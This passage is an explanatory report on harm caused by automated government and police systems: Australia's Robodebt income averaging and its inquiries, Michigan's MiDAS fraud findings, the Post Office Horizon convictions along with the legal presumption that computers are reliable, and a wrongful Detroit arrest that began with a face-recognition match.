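In Australia, a person who disagrees with a welfare decision can ask a tribunal to review it in full and replace it. Numerous tribunal decisions rejected averaging as proof of a debt, which gave the department another warning. According to Beach (2026), in the Federal Court judgment *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the government continued despite these decisions. Recipients who won had their own debts corrected, but the department went on averaging other people's income. The Royal Commission later recommended that the department set up a system for bringing significant tribunal decisions to senior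 officials' attention, and that the tribunal publish them. In Bovens's terms, the tribunal was a forum that could judge an individual debt, but its rulings had no consequences for the scheme.

In 2019 Deanna Amato, who had received one of the debts, took the government to the Federal Court. In September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that aspects of the averaging did not comply with social security law. In November the government announced that it would no longer raise debts solely on averaged income. The court then made its order in Amato's case on 27 November. Carney explains that the order treated the decision to claim the debt as legally irrational because there was no evidence capable of supporting it.

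### The inquiry and the settlements

Beach reports that the scheme claimed A$1.763 billion in unlawful debts from about 433,000 people, of whom 381,000 paid back A$751 million. The department took some of this money from later benefit payments, tax refunds and bank accounts. Carney, citing the Royal Commission, gives a similar total of A$1.751 billion to be refunded or cancelled, but a higher number of people, with 794,000 debts raised against 526,000 people.

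None of these totals separates people who owed nothing from people who had been overpaid by an amount the department never proved. The distinction makes no legal difference, since the department needed evidence in either case. The A$1.763 billion is therefore the total the government had no right to claim, and it is unknown how much of this people did not actually owe.

A class action began on 19 November 2019. When the Federal Court approved a settlement of about A$112 million in June 2021, the claims were mainly that the government had unjustly enriched itself and had been negligent. The money was interest for people whose payments the government had held, and the government also agreed not to pursue the invalid debts, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. The judge called the scheme a "massive failure of public administration".

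After a change of government, Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, led a Royal Commission, an independent public inquiry with power to compel evidence. The commission received more than 958,000 documents from the government and heard evidence from 115 witnesses. The witnesses included mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* recounts. Holmes reported in July 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

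The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) contains 56 numbered recommendations and an unnumbered one. Many of them concern how bad news was passed on within the government. One would require every budget proposal to state whether it needs a change in the law, with any legal advice on that point attached. Another would oblige agency heads to ensure that their staff do their best to help the Ombudsman. The unnumbered recommendation was to repeal the exemption of Cabinet documents from freedom of information requests. The government says it accepted all 56 recommendations, fully or in principle, but that figure does not include the unnumbered one.

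The inquiry's evidence also reopened the class action. The claimants now alleged misfeasance in public office, a civil wrong in which an official misuses a public power knowingly or with reckless indifference to whether the act is lawful. On 23 June 2026 Beach set aside the 2021 settlement and approved a new one. The government will pay A$475 million in compensation, A$13.5 million in legal costs and up to A$60 million to administer the scheme. For the first time, the settlement covers people who developed a psychiatric illness because a recipient had died. Any unclaimed compensation goes back to the government.

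Justice Beach called the scheme a fiasco and wrote that its authors had acted in "contumelious disregard of individual rights". But the case settled, so no court has decided after a trial which official knew what. Taxpayers will bear the total cost, which Carney estimates at A$2.4 billion, well above the A$1 billion that the planners had hoped to save.

### Two findings of corruption

Holmes also wrote a confidential chapter, in which she referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, a new federal body that investigates serious corruption. The commission first decided, in April 2024, to take no action. After complaints from the public, its official watchdog found that the commission's head had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six. A retired High Court judge, Geoffrey Nettle, reconsidered the referrals and concluded that all six should be investigated.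 Deputy Commissioner Kylie Kilgour led the investigation, held 35 days of private hearings, and published the results on 11 March 2026.

She found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at the Department of Human Services, intentionally misled officials at the Department of Social Services in 2015, while the two departments were preparing the Cabinet paper. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at the Department of Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017, during the investigation that ended with Glenn's report. According to Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*, Wilson had concealed legal advice that the scheme was unlawful.

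Neither official will face prosecution as a result. The commission can find corruption if the conduct was more likely than not, while a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. The commission can also compel people to answer questions that might incriminate them, but prosecutors may not use those answers against them. This rule covered the two officials' most important admissions, and the commission concluded that without them there was too little admissible evidence to refer either case to prosecutors. Both officials had retired from the public service (The Point, *Robodebt findings spark calls to fix NACC and protect whistleblowers*, 2026).

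The other four were Morrison, who was prime minister from 2018 to 2022, and three senior public servants: Kathryn Campbell, who headed the Department of Human Services; Annette Musolino, its chief lawyer; and Catherine Halbert of the Department of Social Services. The Royal Commission had made adverse findings about all of them, but Kilgour concluded that none had engaged in corrupt conduct.

In Morrison's case the reason was that he was entitled to rely on his departments' advice. The Royal Commission had been more critical, noting that he had read in February 2015 that averaging would need legislation and had agreed that officials should prepare it. The paper that went to Cabinet in March did not mention this requirement, and the Royal Commission thought his failure to ask why deserved investigation. The two bodies therefore differed over how much a minister must do to check what officials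 tell him. Kilgour's answer is defensible as a reading of corruption law, under which an honest failure to notice is not corrupt. But it is undemanding as a general standard for ministers, because it holds them responsible for less if they ask fewer questions.

The three public servants had faced allegations of concealment or dishonest advice. Campbell, for example, had allegedly told a PwC consultant not to deliver a report that might have exposed the scheme's illegality. Kilgour's investigators asked PwC for any record of such an instruction, and the eight documents they received contained none. The Royal Commission's findings about Halbert and Wilson were almost identical, since both had dealt with the Ombudsman in 2017, but Kilgour found corruption only in Wilson's case.

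Both corruption findings concern what one official told another. This is partly because the law defines corrupt conduct to include anything that could impair a public official's honest or impartial work, which clearly covers deceiving the Ombudsman. The definition also covers breaches of public trust, but Holmes had referred particular events of 2015, 2017 and 2018, and the commission said it was not re-examining the whole scheme. It did not decide whether anyone should be held responsible for claiming debts from 433,000 people without evidence, or for continuing after tribunals had rejected the method.

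Robodebt is therefore an awkward example of a responsibility gap. The calculation was simple enough to do on paper, and lawyers had identified the fault before the first letter went out. Several people had enough information to stop the scheme. Blame was hard to assign because of how that information moved between two departments, a minister, a Cabinet committee and an Ombudsman, who could each point to something they had not been told.

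### New powers for computers and an unfinished framework

According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals* (2026), Kilgour made no recommendations of her own because the government had already implemented the inquiry's recommended changes to budget proposals and to dealings with the Ombudsman. Those changes should make it harder to hide a legal problem. Carney thinks that people can again get an individual automated decision corrected, but that the reforms do little to prevent a faulty system from harming many people at once.

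In two of its recommendations, the Royal Commission asked the government to "consider" measures that would address that risk. The first was a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, under which agencies would tell people that they use automation, publish the rules behind it and provide a clear path to review. The second was a body with power to audit the systems. Because the Commission asked only for consideration, the government could accept both recommendations without promising a law.

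The government started work on the framework. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2024) describes a consultation that ran from November 2024 to January 2025 and drew more than 40 submissions. In August 2025 the department said it would use the responses to help develop the reform. The framework still did not exist when Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill in September 2026.

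Parliament has authorised computers to make decisions through provisions in individual statutes. By 2024 federal laws contained 46 such provisions, many without any safeguards, according to Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026), in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*. The provisions have a legal purpose. In the *Pintarich* case of 2018, a federal court held that a computer-generated letter was not a decision because no official had made up their mind. But a provision that allows a computer to decide does not require the agency to have evidence for the computer's conclusions.

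In 2026 the Australian government proposed a bill to limit the cost of the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which pays for the support that disabled Australians need. According to Brennan and colleagues, the May 2026 text would let the head of the agency that runs the scheme use computer programs even for decisions that involve discretion or an "evaluative judgment". They know of no earlier Australian law that expressly allows this.

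They explain the difference with an invented benefit for everyone listed as a citizen in a particular database. A computer can check the list as well as a clerk can. Deciding how much support someone needs is different, because two careful officials could weigh the same facts and reach different answers. A computer could also produce a figure, but someone would have to choose the weights beforehand, as the 52 programmers did with speeding.

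The government's stated aim was "high quality, efficient and timely services". It spoke of automating "low-value, routine claims" that meet clear criteria, as quoted by UTS (2026), the university where the three critics work. Santow and Sacher write there that they would have been less worried if the bill had been limited to such claims. They object that its wording also covers decisions about who gets support and how much. The bill required guidance on using automation but did not specify its content, and it allowed the minister to extend automation to other kinds of decision by regulation.

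The May text also weakened the review of automated decisions. Ordinarily, a more senior officer reviews a contested decision about disability support. For automated decisions, the text replaced this review with a power for the head of the agency to intervene. Santow and Sacher warn that officials use similar powers in immigration only in highly exceptional cases.

*Robodebt encore* (Weisenberger, 2026) reports that Parliament passed the bill on 19 August 2026 and that it received royal assent the next day. The critics wrote before the final votes, so their account applies to the Act only where Parliament left those clauses unchanged.

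Aged care shows what can happen when staff have no power to correct a computer. Older people's funding for care now depends on an assessment tool that the health department introduced in July 2024. A human assessor meets the person and enters the answers, but had to accept the level of funding the tool produced, even if the assessor could see it was wrong. By March 2026 people had made 834 requests for review, though, as with contested fines, that number does not measure how often the tool was wrong. The Ombudsman opened an investigation.

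According to Kate Chaney's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), a revolt in the Senate has since forced the government to allow overrides, but only where the tool's result is "clearly incorrect". This limit matters because decisions about care funding involve a good deal of judgement. An assessor may think a frail person needs more help than the tool allows but still be unable to call the result clearly incorrect.

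Chaney introduced the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill on 7 September 2026 as a private member's bill, one from an individual member rather than the government. It would require all federal agencies to follow the same rules: disclose where they use automated decisions, give people a fast right to review, and ensure that a person oversees high-risk decisions and can override them.

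The power to override would have solved the assessors' problem in aged care, but it would have helped less with Robodebt, where staff applied the same averages by hand in 2015. Disclosure might have helped more if it had included the rule itself, as the Royal Commission later recommended. Anyone who knew how casual work is paid could have found the fault by reading the formula, without seeing any recipient's file.

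## Fraud accusations from computer records: Michigan's unemployment agency and the British Post Office

Under Robodebt, people were mostly told that they owed money, but public bodies in Michigan and Britain also used computer records to accuse people of dishonesty. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used software to decide whether people had committed fraud, often without an employee looking at the case. The government-owned British Post Office prosecuted people who ran its branches over losses shown in an accounting system called Horizon. Investigators, prosecutors and courts handled those cases, yet most ended in a wrongful conviction.

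### How MiDAS made a finding of fraud

Contractors helped build the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which began processing new unemployment claims in October 2013. The state's unemployment agency wanted software that could decide as many parts of a claim as possible, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), an account of a federal appeal over the system.

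MiDAS applied fixed rules arranged in logic trees, where the answer to each condition leads to another condition or to a result. The software compared claimants' reports with their employers' and sent the claimant a questionnaire when the two did not match. If the claimant did not return the questionnaire, or chose certain multiple-choice answers, the software made a finding of fraud.

Fraud means deceiving the agency on purpose, and an unanswered questionnaire is poor evidence of that. Claimants who later sued said the agency had put the questionnaires in online accounts that they had no reason to check once they were back at work. In April 2016 the state's auditor found that the agency had not properly notified people it accused in 2014, so they could not appeal in time, as Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports.

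The mismatch could also be false. Employers reported wages by the quarter, while people claimed benefits by the week, and the agency often averaged the quarterly wages across the weeks, much as Robodebt averaged yearly earnings. Someone who lost a job partway through a quarter and then claimed benefits could therefore appear to have hidden earnings in every week of the claim.

Michigan law at the time added a fraud penalty of four times the overpayment, once the overpayment reached $500. A claimant found to have fraudulently received $1,000 had to repay it with a $4,000 penalty, for a total of $5,000 before interest. Someone who had made an honest mistake would have owed only the $1,000, so four-fifths of the bill depended on intent, which the software had inferred from a form. If averaging had produced the overpayment, the person owed nothing.

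The agency could then take the money from wages and tax refunds without first winning in court. Challenging an accusation was slow. Northern Express, a newspaper in northern Michigan, describes a claimant named Martin who needed a year and a half to clear her name and did not learn the details of the one against her until the end.

### What the 93% error rate measures

The agency stopped automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and began checking the old ones with the US Department of Labor the next year. The system had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud. By the end of 2016, reviewers had checked 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93%, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017), an article in a trade union newspaper. The agency's director, Julia Dale, has since accepted the figure in a letter to the state's auditor,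 which said the system had "a 93% error rate in making false fraud findings" and blamed the administration of a former governor, Rick Snyder (Dale, 2023).

The 93% error rate applies only to the 22,427 cases in the first review, which MiDAS had decided alone, though it is sometimes quoted as if it covered everything the software did. Even if every unreviewed finding had been correct, 39% of the 53,633 findings would still have been wrong. The 93% refers to findings of fraud, and some of the people cleared may still have been overpaid by mistake.

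Reviewers then turned to roughly 28,000 cases that the computer had flagged as fraud but in which staff had played some part. By May 2017 they had checked 14,454 of these and overturned 6,872, or 47.5%, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

The error rate was about half as high when staff were involved. The staff may not account for the whole difference, because the agency did not assign cases at random and the ones that reached an employee may have been stronger to begin with. In 72% of the reversals, or nearly 5,000 cases, the cause was that the agency had averaged quarterly wages. An employee who starts from an averaged wage is in the same position as the Centrelink officers who applied Robodebt's method by hand.

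The agency finished the review in August 2017 and said it was refunding more than $20.8 million (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017). In settling an earlier lawsuit, it had already agreed to many of the changes, including having trained staff review every potential fraud case. The refunds did not cover harm that followed from losing the money, such as a bankruptcy, an eviction or a lost job, and people who wanted compensation for that had to go to court.

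### Suing the state of Michigan

Under the doctrine of sovereign immunity, a US federal court generally can't order a state to pay damages unless the state or Congress has allowed it. Grant Bauserman, Karl Williams and Teddy Broe therefore sued the agency in Michigan's courts in 2015. They argued that the agency had violated the due-process clause of the Michigan constitution, which forbids the state from taking someone's property without fair procedure, including notice and a chance to respond.

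The plaintiffs first had to show that they had met a deadline. People who sue the state for this kind of harm must give notice within six months, and the courts disagreed about when that period began. If it began with the letter announcing the finding of fraud, people who had never seen the letter could lose their claim before they knew they had one. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the period began on the day the state took the money, which meant that Bauserman and Broe had met the deadline but Williams had not.

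The second dispute was whether the constitution entitled them to money. On 26 July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled four to three in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) that it did. Justice Megan Cavanagh wrote that if the state violates constitutional rights, "it is liable for the harm it causes", as quoted in the Associated Press's *State can be sued over fraud accusations* (2022). However, courts will not award damages if the constitution leaves enforcement of the right to another branch of government, or if another branch has already provided an adequate remedy. In a separate opinion, the court held that governmental immunity is no defence to such a claim, according to the Institute for Justice's *Michigan*.

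Three months later the state's attorney general announced a $20 million settlement. Bauserman had by then been in court for seven years. But MiDAS had also searched claims going back to 2007, and InsuranceNewsNet's *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system* quotes the plaintiffs' lawyer, Jennifer Lord, worrying that people with decade-old claims might have no remedy.

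### Suing the officials and the contractors

Patti Cahoo and several other claimants instead sued individual officials and three companies in federal court, under a civil rights statute that lets people claim damages from anyone who violates their federal rights while using state power. Sovereign immunity does not protect officials sued personally, but qualified immunity can. Under that defence, an official has to pay only if the conduct violated a right that was "clearly established" at the time, which usually means that earlier cases had made it obvious the conduct was unlawful.

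In January 2019 a federal appeals court let the due-process claim against the officials go ahead, according to Midpage's summary, *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019). At that early stage the court had to assume that the claimants' allegations were true. It drew on old rules about notice and hearings, including a 1969 Supreme Court decision against taking part of a worker's wages before any hearing.

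By the second appeal, both sides had gathered evidence, and two officials remained in the case, Steven Geskey and Sharon Moffett-Massey. The same court ruled for them in 2023, holding that the claimants had not shown that these supervisors violated a clearly established right. FindLaw has the text of the opinion, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.*

Qualified immunity exists so that officials are not afraid to act when the law is uncertain. With automation, it favours the first official to use a new kind of system, because a court that wants a close precedent will not find one. Officials who use such a system later have more warning. The duty to give notice before taking property was old, but no earlier case concerned supervisors of software that made fraud findings.

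The three companies were Fast Enterprises, which developed MiDAS; SAS, an analytics company; and CSG Government Solutions, a consultancy that reported on the project. Private contractors have a weaker claim to qualified immunity, which the US Supreme Court refused in 1997 to the guards of a privately run prison. But a company can argue that it only delivered software and so did not exercise the state's power. It can also argue that the agency chose the rules. Justia's account gives that argument some support, because it describes the agency as having programmed the logic trees and wanted to automate as much decision-making as possible. Each claimant also has to trace a loss to the part that a particular company supplied. Someone whose trouble began with an averaged wage may have no case against a company that worked on a different component.

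Each of these defences is reasonable on its own. A builder who follows a client's drawings is not usually to blame for how the client uses the house. But a software supplier often knows better than the agency how a rule will affect thousands of cases, and a claimant cannot know who proposed the rule. The 2023 appeal was decided on the officials' immunity, so the court did not rule on what a supplier owes to people accused because of its software.

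The state did not punish the developer, Fast Enterprises, commercially either. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan changed unemployment rules. Now 648,000 may have to repay benefits* (2021) reports that the state kept extending the company's contract year by year after the scandal, including a $4.28 million extension in autumn 2020. An agency official conceded that the state was poorly placed to replace the company before the contract ran out. Dale wrote in 2023 that the agency had begun work with Deloitte on a $78 million replacement.

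### How a Horizon shortfall became a conviction

Subpostmasters are self-employed people who run post office branches, often inside their own shops. From 1999 they had to keep their accounts in Horizon, a system built by the technology company Fujitsu. Horizon recorded each sale and payment and calculated how much cash and stock the branch should have. If the till held less cash than Horizon's figure, the Post Office told the subpostmaster to pay the difference, known as a shortfall.

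A software fault could create a shortfall that looked the same as theft from the figures alone, even though no money had gone missing. In 2015 a subpostmistress in Dalmellington, Scotland, tried to record a transfer of £8,000. The screen froze, she pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the transfer four times, so her accounts showed £24,000 that did not exist.

Many subpostmasters paid such sums from savings or loans. Those who couldn't pay still had to confirm the accounts at the end of the accounting period to keep trading. If they confirmed a figure they knew did not match the cash, they had signed a false account, which is a crime. The Post Office investigated and prosecuted cases itself. It could charge theft and then accept a guilty plea to false accounting, sometimes on condition that the defendant did not blame Horizon. This gave defendants facing prison a strong reason to plead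 guilty, and after a guilty plea no court examined whether the shortfall was real.

More than 700 branch managers were convicted between 1999 and 2015. The public inquiry put the number of people prosecuted at about 1,000, including cases brought by other prosecutors. City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs 'maintained fiction' on faulty Horizon system* reports that 50 to 60 of them were not convicted and about 236 went to prison.

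### The presumption that a computer works

English criminal courts once required anyone relying on a computer record to show that nobody had misused the computer, that it had been working properly, and that any fault had not affected the output. A speaker in the House of Lords explained this rule, section 69 of a 1984 statute on police powers and evidence, in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). Parliament repealed the section in 1999, with effect from 2000, as the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, had recommended. The Commission thought the requirement burdensome and believed that most computer errors were either immediately obvious or came from wrong data entry.

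The Post Office supported the repeal in its response to the Law Commission's consultation, according to Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*. It began prosecutions based on Horizon in the year the repeal took effect.

Since then the courts have applied a common-law (judge-made) presumption that a computer was operating correctly "unless there is evidence to the contrary", as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) puts it. In principle the burden of proof remains on the prosecution. The defendant only has to point to some evidence that the computer may have gone wrong, and the prosecution must then prove that it was working.

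Defendants in Horizon cases could rarely produce evidence of faults, because it was in Fujitsu's error logs and in complaints from other branches, and the Post Office controlled access to both. It told many subpostmasters that nobody else was having such problems. A defendant could ask the prosecution to disclose the logs, but a court would want a reason to think that they contained something relevant, and the best reason was usually in the logs. Defendants who had just lost their livelihoods could not afford an expert. They could say only that they had not stolen the money and that the figures must be wrong, and a jury could think that a thief would say the same.

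What to change depends on whether the presumption that computers work correctly or the Post Office's conduct caused the convictions. The technology news site DIGIT reports that the government has blamed deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence. This explanation has considerable merit, because a prosecutor who hides an error log can mislead a court under almost any rule of evidence. But the presumption let the Post Office rely on Horizon's records as long as it kept the faults hidden. If it had first had to prove that Horizon was working, silence about the faults would have left a gap in its case.

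The older rule was not a reliable protection either. Patricia Owen, who ran a branch using an earlier Post Office program called Capture, denied stealing £6,000, but a court convicted her in 1998, when section 69 was still in force. Flinders's *UK government risks 'perpetuating' Post Office injustice through response to Capture appeals* recounts that Owen died in 2003 and that her case went to the Court of Appeal in October 2025. The judges may uphold the conviction, but if they quash it, her case will be an example of evidence from a faulty program being admitted despite a rule that required proof of reliability. One known weakness of section 69 was that a signed certificate could satisfy it even if the person who signed had not looked for faults.

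### From the High Court to an Act of Parliament

The subpostmasters' breakthrough came in a civil case, *Bates v Post Office*. Alan Bates and 554 others sued together, which let them pool their money and compare what had happened in their branches. The High Court judge, Peter Fraser, gave two important judgments in 2019. In the first, on the contract, he found that the Post Office owed subpostmasters a duty of good faith and could not treat an account as agreed when the subpostmaster disputed it. In the second, on Horizon, he found in December that bugs could cause shortfalls and had done so many times, that the first version of the system was not remotely robust, and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts without the subpostmaster knowing.

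The Post Office settled for about £58 million, most of which went on the claimants' legal costs. A civil judgment can't overturn a criminal conviction, so people who had been convicted had to appeal separately.

Josephine Hamilton and 41 others appealed their convictions in *Hamilton v Post Office*. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of the convictions for two reasons. The Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon and disclose its problems, so the defendants could not have a fair trial. It had also behaved so badly that the prosecutions were an affront to the conscience of the court and should never have taken place. The court dismissed the other three appeals because those prosecutions had not depended on Horizon's figures.

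The judgment also dealt with what the Post Office had known. In July 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister at its law firm, advised that an expert witness from Fujitsu had not told courts about bugs he knew of, and that this had put the Post Office in breach of its duties as a prosecutor. People convicted on such evidence did not learn of Clarke's advice for another seven years.

Individual appeals were slow, and a television drama in January 2024 made the public impatient. By May, after more than 100 successful appeals, Parliament had passed the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act. It quashed convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland that met certain conditions, including ones on the type of offence, the dates and the branch's use of Horizon. Ministers expected it to cover about 900 people. The Ministry of Justice had identified 611 quashed convictions by early 2026, according to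 The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from 're-traumatising' redress system* (2026). Another 174 people had not answered its letters.

Parliament does not normally overturn court decisions, and the Act does so without anyone examining individual cases, so it may have cleared some people who really did steal. It seems right that the prosecutor's side should bear that consequence, because it destroyed or hid the evidence that could have distinguished the guilty from the innocent. The Act does not cover convictions based on Capture or other earlier systems. The Post Office's chairman told MPs in January 2026 that legislation should overturn those too, yet the Post Office is contesting the first appeals, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office chair defends 'inappropriate and harmful' position on Capture appeals*. In October the government announced an independent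 investigation of the software used before Horizon.

### The inquiry, the police and the bill

A retired judge, Wyn Williams, has led a public inquiry into Horizon. The inquiry became statutory in 2021, and the first volume of his report, on the harm and compensation, appeared in July 2025. He found a "real possibility" that Horizon had contributed to 13 suicides. He also found that several senior people at the Post Office knew that the first version of Horizon, in use until 2010, could make errors, as The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers* reports.

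The volumes on who was to blame have not yet been published. Williams said in July 2026 that they were some months away. UA.News' *UK police focus on 15 suspects in Horizon case*, citing the BBC, gives early 2027 as the date.

The police are conducting a separate criminal investigation, Operation Olympos, into possible perjury and perverting the course of justice. According to Rowe's *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe*, in November 2026 they were focusing on 15 suspects out of more than 50 people of interest and had interviewed 12 of the 15 under caution. Prosecutors had not yet decided whether to charge anyone. Earlier that year, the commander in charge had said that files would be ready in late 2027 or early 2028 if he had 210 investigators, but he had only 135.

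The public has paid nearly all of the compensation. By 30 September 2026 the Horizon schemes had paid about £1.73 billion to more than 14,000 people, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. Fujitsu has accepted a "moral obligation" to contribute, but when a parliamentary committee reported on the schemes in early 2026, the company had paid nothing and had refused to make an interim payment.

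Fujitsu's legal position helps to explain why its obligation is so far only moral. It had a contract with the Post Office but none with the subpostmasters. People can sue for negligence without a contract, but English courts are reluctant to let them recover purely financial losses from a company they never dealt with. The Post Office could have a claim against Fujitsu, but it would have to explain why it kept prosecuting people while it knew of the faults.

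### The review of the presumption

IALS's *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020) sets out a different rule, proposed by a group of lawyers and computer scientists whom the Ministry of Justice had asked for recommendations. Anyone relying on a computer record would first have to disclose basic information about the system, such as its known faults and how its owner deals with them. If that raised doubts, the same party would have to prove that the faults had not affected the record. This would address the difficulty defendants faced in Horizon cases, because they would get the error log before having to say what was in it.

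The ministry opened a formal call for evidence in January 2025. Lawal, Paul and colleagues (2025) argued in *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence* that the prosecution should bear the burden of proof. The main objection is that ordinary trials would take much longer if prosecutors had to prove that every phone and email server was working, since nearly all evidence now comes from computers. Computer Weekly reports that the ministry therefore suggested distinguishing text messages and social media posts from evidence that software itself generates.

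That distinction seems workable for most cases. When a prosecutor produces a threatening text message, the usual question is who sent it, and the phone company's computers do not determine that. A Horizon shortfall was different because the program calculated it by adding up thousands of entries, and no witness had seen the money disappear. A face match or a calculated speed would belong in the same category as the Horizon shortfall.

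In early 2026 Shami Chakrabarti, a Labour member of the House of Lords, proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would have abolished the presumption and required the courts to make rules for testing computer evidence. JUSTICE's *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), a briefing by a law reform charity, supported an earlier version of the amendment and cited the growing use of AI. The government preferred to change the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts manage cases.

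During the debate on 10 March, members thanked the minister for her efforts but complained that the presumption would remain. Parallel Parliament records that Beeban Kidron called the plan a "quick fix" and asked how someone harmed by a glitch could prove it without access to the system. Her question is a fair test of any new procedure. Even with the presumption in place, disclosure rules would help if they gave defendants the fault records early, but rules that only invited defendants to raise a doubt would leave them in Hamilton's position.

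### Nobody deciding and everybody deciding

In thousands of Michigan cases, no person decided that the claimant had committed fraud. Every conviction in Britain involved several people who could have stopped it. An investigator could have looked for a fault, a prosecutor could have dropped the charge, and a jury could have acquitted.

The British safeguards failed because they all depended on Horizon. Investigators started from Horizon's figure, prosecutors relied on the investigators, and the court presumed that Horizon had been working properly. Michigan employees' work had the same weakness when they relied on averaged wages. A reviewer in either system would have needed evidence that the computer had not supplied, such as weekly payslips in Michigan or a list of Horizon's known bugs in Britain.

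The human decisions also made the British errors harder to correct. Michigan's agency could reopen its own findings, and it reviewed most of them within about two years of switching off the automatic feature. The British convictions had the authority of a court, so subpostmasters had to overturn them one at a time until Parliament intervened, almost 25 years after the first prosecutions.

But people who take part in a decision leave evidence about what they knew. British police can investigate whether a witness lied about Horizon or a manager hid a warning, because those people made statements and received advice. A MiDAS finding had no author who could have lied about it. The claimants had to sue supervisors for allowing the system to run, and the courts found that no settled rule was close enough to cover that. Michigan's taxpayers paid, as Britain's have so far, though some of the individuals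 in Britain may still be tried.

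## Arrests and police stops that began with a false match

In cases that begin with a false match, the crime is usually real, but the police arrest the wrong person because a computer has linked a face to the wrong record. Michigan's unemployment agency and the British Post Office, by contrast, knew whom they were accusing but wrongly believed those people had been dishonest.

### What a face search reports

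Police begin a face search with a picture of an unknown person, called the probe image, which is often a still from a security camera. Software turns the face into a digital code, compares it with the codes of photographs in a database, such as mugshots or driving licences, and gives each photograph a similarity score. The program usually lists the closest photographs, ranked by score, as Steinberg, Mordechai-Strongin, Yu and colleagues (2023) explain in their *First Amended Complaint*, filed for Robert Williams of Detroit. A program that always lists the 20 closest photographs will do so even if the culprit isn't in the database.

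Suppose the program shows "93 percent" beside one of the photographs. The number is a measure of how similar the software finds the two faces, on a scale chosen by its developer. It is not the probability that they belong to the same person, which also depends on how many other people would score as high and whether the culprit is in the database. It is not a 93 percent chance of guilt either, because even a correctly identified person may have done nothing wrong.

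An example with invented figures shows how far a match's similarity score can exceed the chance that it is correct. A database holds photographs of ten million people, and the software wrongly reports a match once in every million comparisons between different people, so each search produces about ten innocent matches. If the culprit is also in the database and the software finds him, there are about 11 matches, and one picked at random has about a 9% chance of being him. If he isn't in the database, the chance is zero. All of the innocent matches could still score 93% or more.

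Police can require a higher score before the software reports a match. If that cut the false-match rate to one in 100 million, only about one search in ten would turn up an innocent person, but the software would also miss more culprits. Published error rates can be too optimistic. The *First Amended Complaint* points out that a large US government study of demographic differences used good photographs rather than surveillance footage. The same study found that false-match rates could differ by a factor of 100 between people from different countries.

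James Craig, Detroit's police chief when Williams was arrested, said that if his officers used the technology by itself, it would misidentify people about 96% of the time. His rough estimate is close to the error rate in the example, where 91% of matches are wrong even when the culprit is in the database.

### Robert Williams and the people who approved his arrest

In October 2018 a man in a baseball cap stole five watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. The following account comes from Williams's lawyers. The city later settled without admitting liability.

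The Detroit police did nothing about the theft for five months. Then a detective, Levan Adams, chose a dark, blurred still in which the cap hid part of the thief's face, and asked for a face search. Adams or the department's analyst could have rejected the picture as too poor, but the analyst forwarded it to the Michigan State Police. Their search matched it to Williams's expired driving licence. The state also had a newer licence photograph of him, and its absence from the likely matches should have made the state police doubt the result. Their report gave no score and did not show the other candidates. In it, they warned in capital letters that the match was only a lead and did not justify an arrest.

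Another detective, Donald Bussa, took over in May 2019. He could have checked where Williams was at the time of the theft. Williams was on his way home from work outside Detroit. A Shinola salesperson had spoken to the thief in person, but the company did not want to make its employees appear in court, so Bussa showed six photographs to a security contractor who had seen the thief only on video. She had a still from the video with her, and a detective had told her about the face match. She picked Williams. Her choice added very little evidence, because she was repeating the comparison the software had already made.

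Bussa asked for an arrest warrant the same day. According to the lawsuit, he wrote that facial recognition had produced a "hit" and omitted that the contractor was not an eyewitness. A sergeant who worked in timekeeping and had no investigative experience approved the request. The county prosecutor's office authorised the warrant in August, and a magistrate issued it. The prosecutor and the magistrate could each have asked to see the video, which Bussa had not sent, or asked who had picked out Williams and how.

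The department had one more chance to prevent the arrest in September 2019, when it stopped allowing face searches for non-violent thefts, but nobody withdrew the warrant for Williams. Officers arrested him in front of his wife and daughters in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represented him, says in *Williams v. City of Detroit* that his was the first publicly reported wrongful arrest from a face match.

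### What Detroit agreed to change

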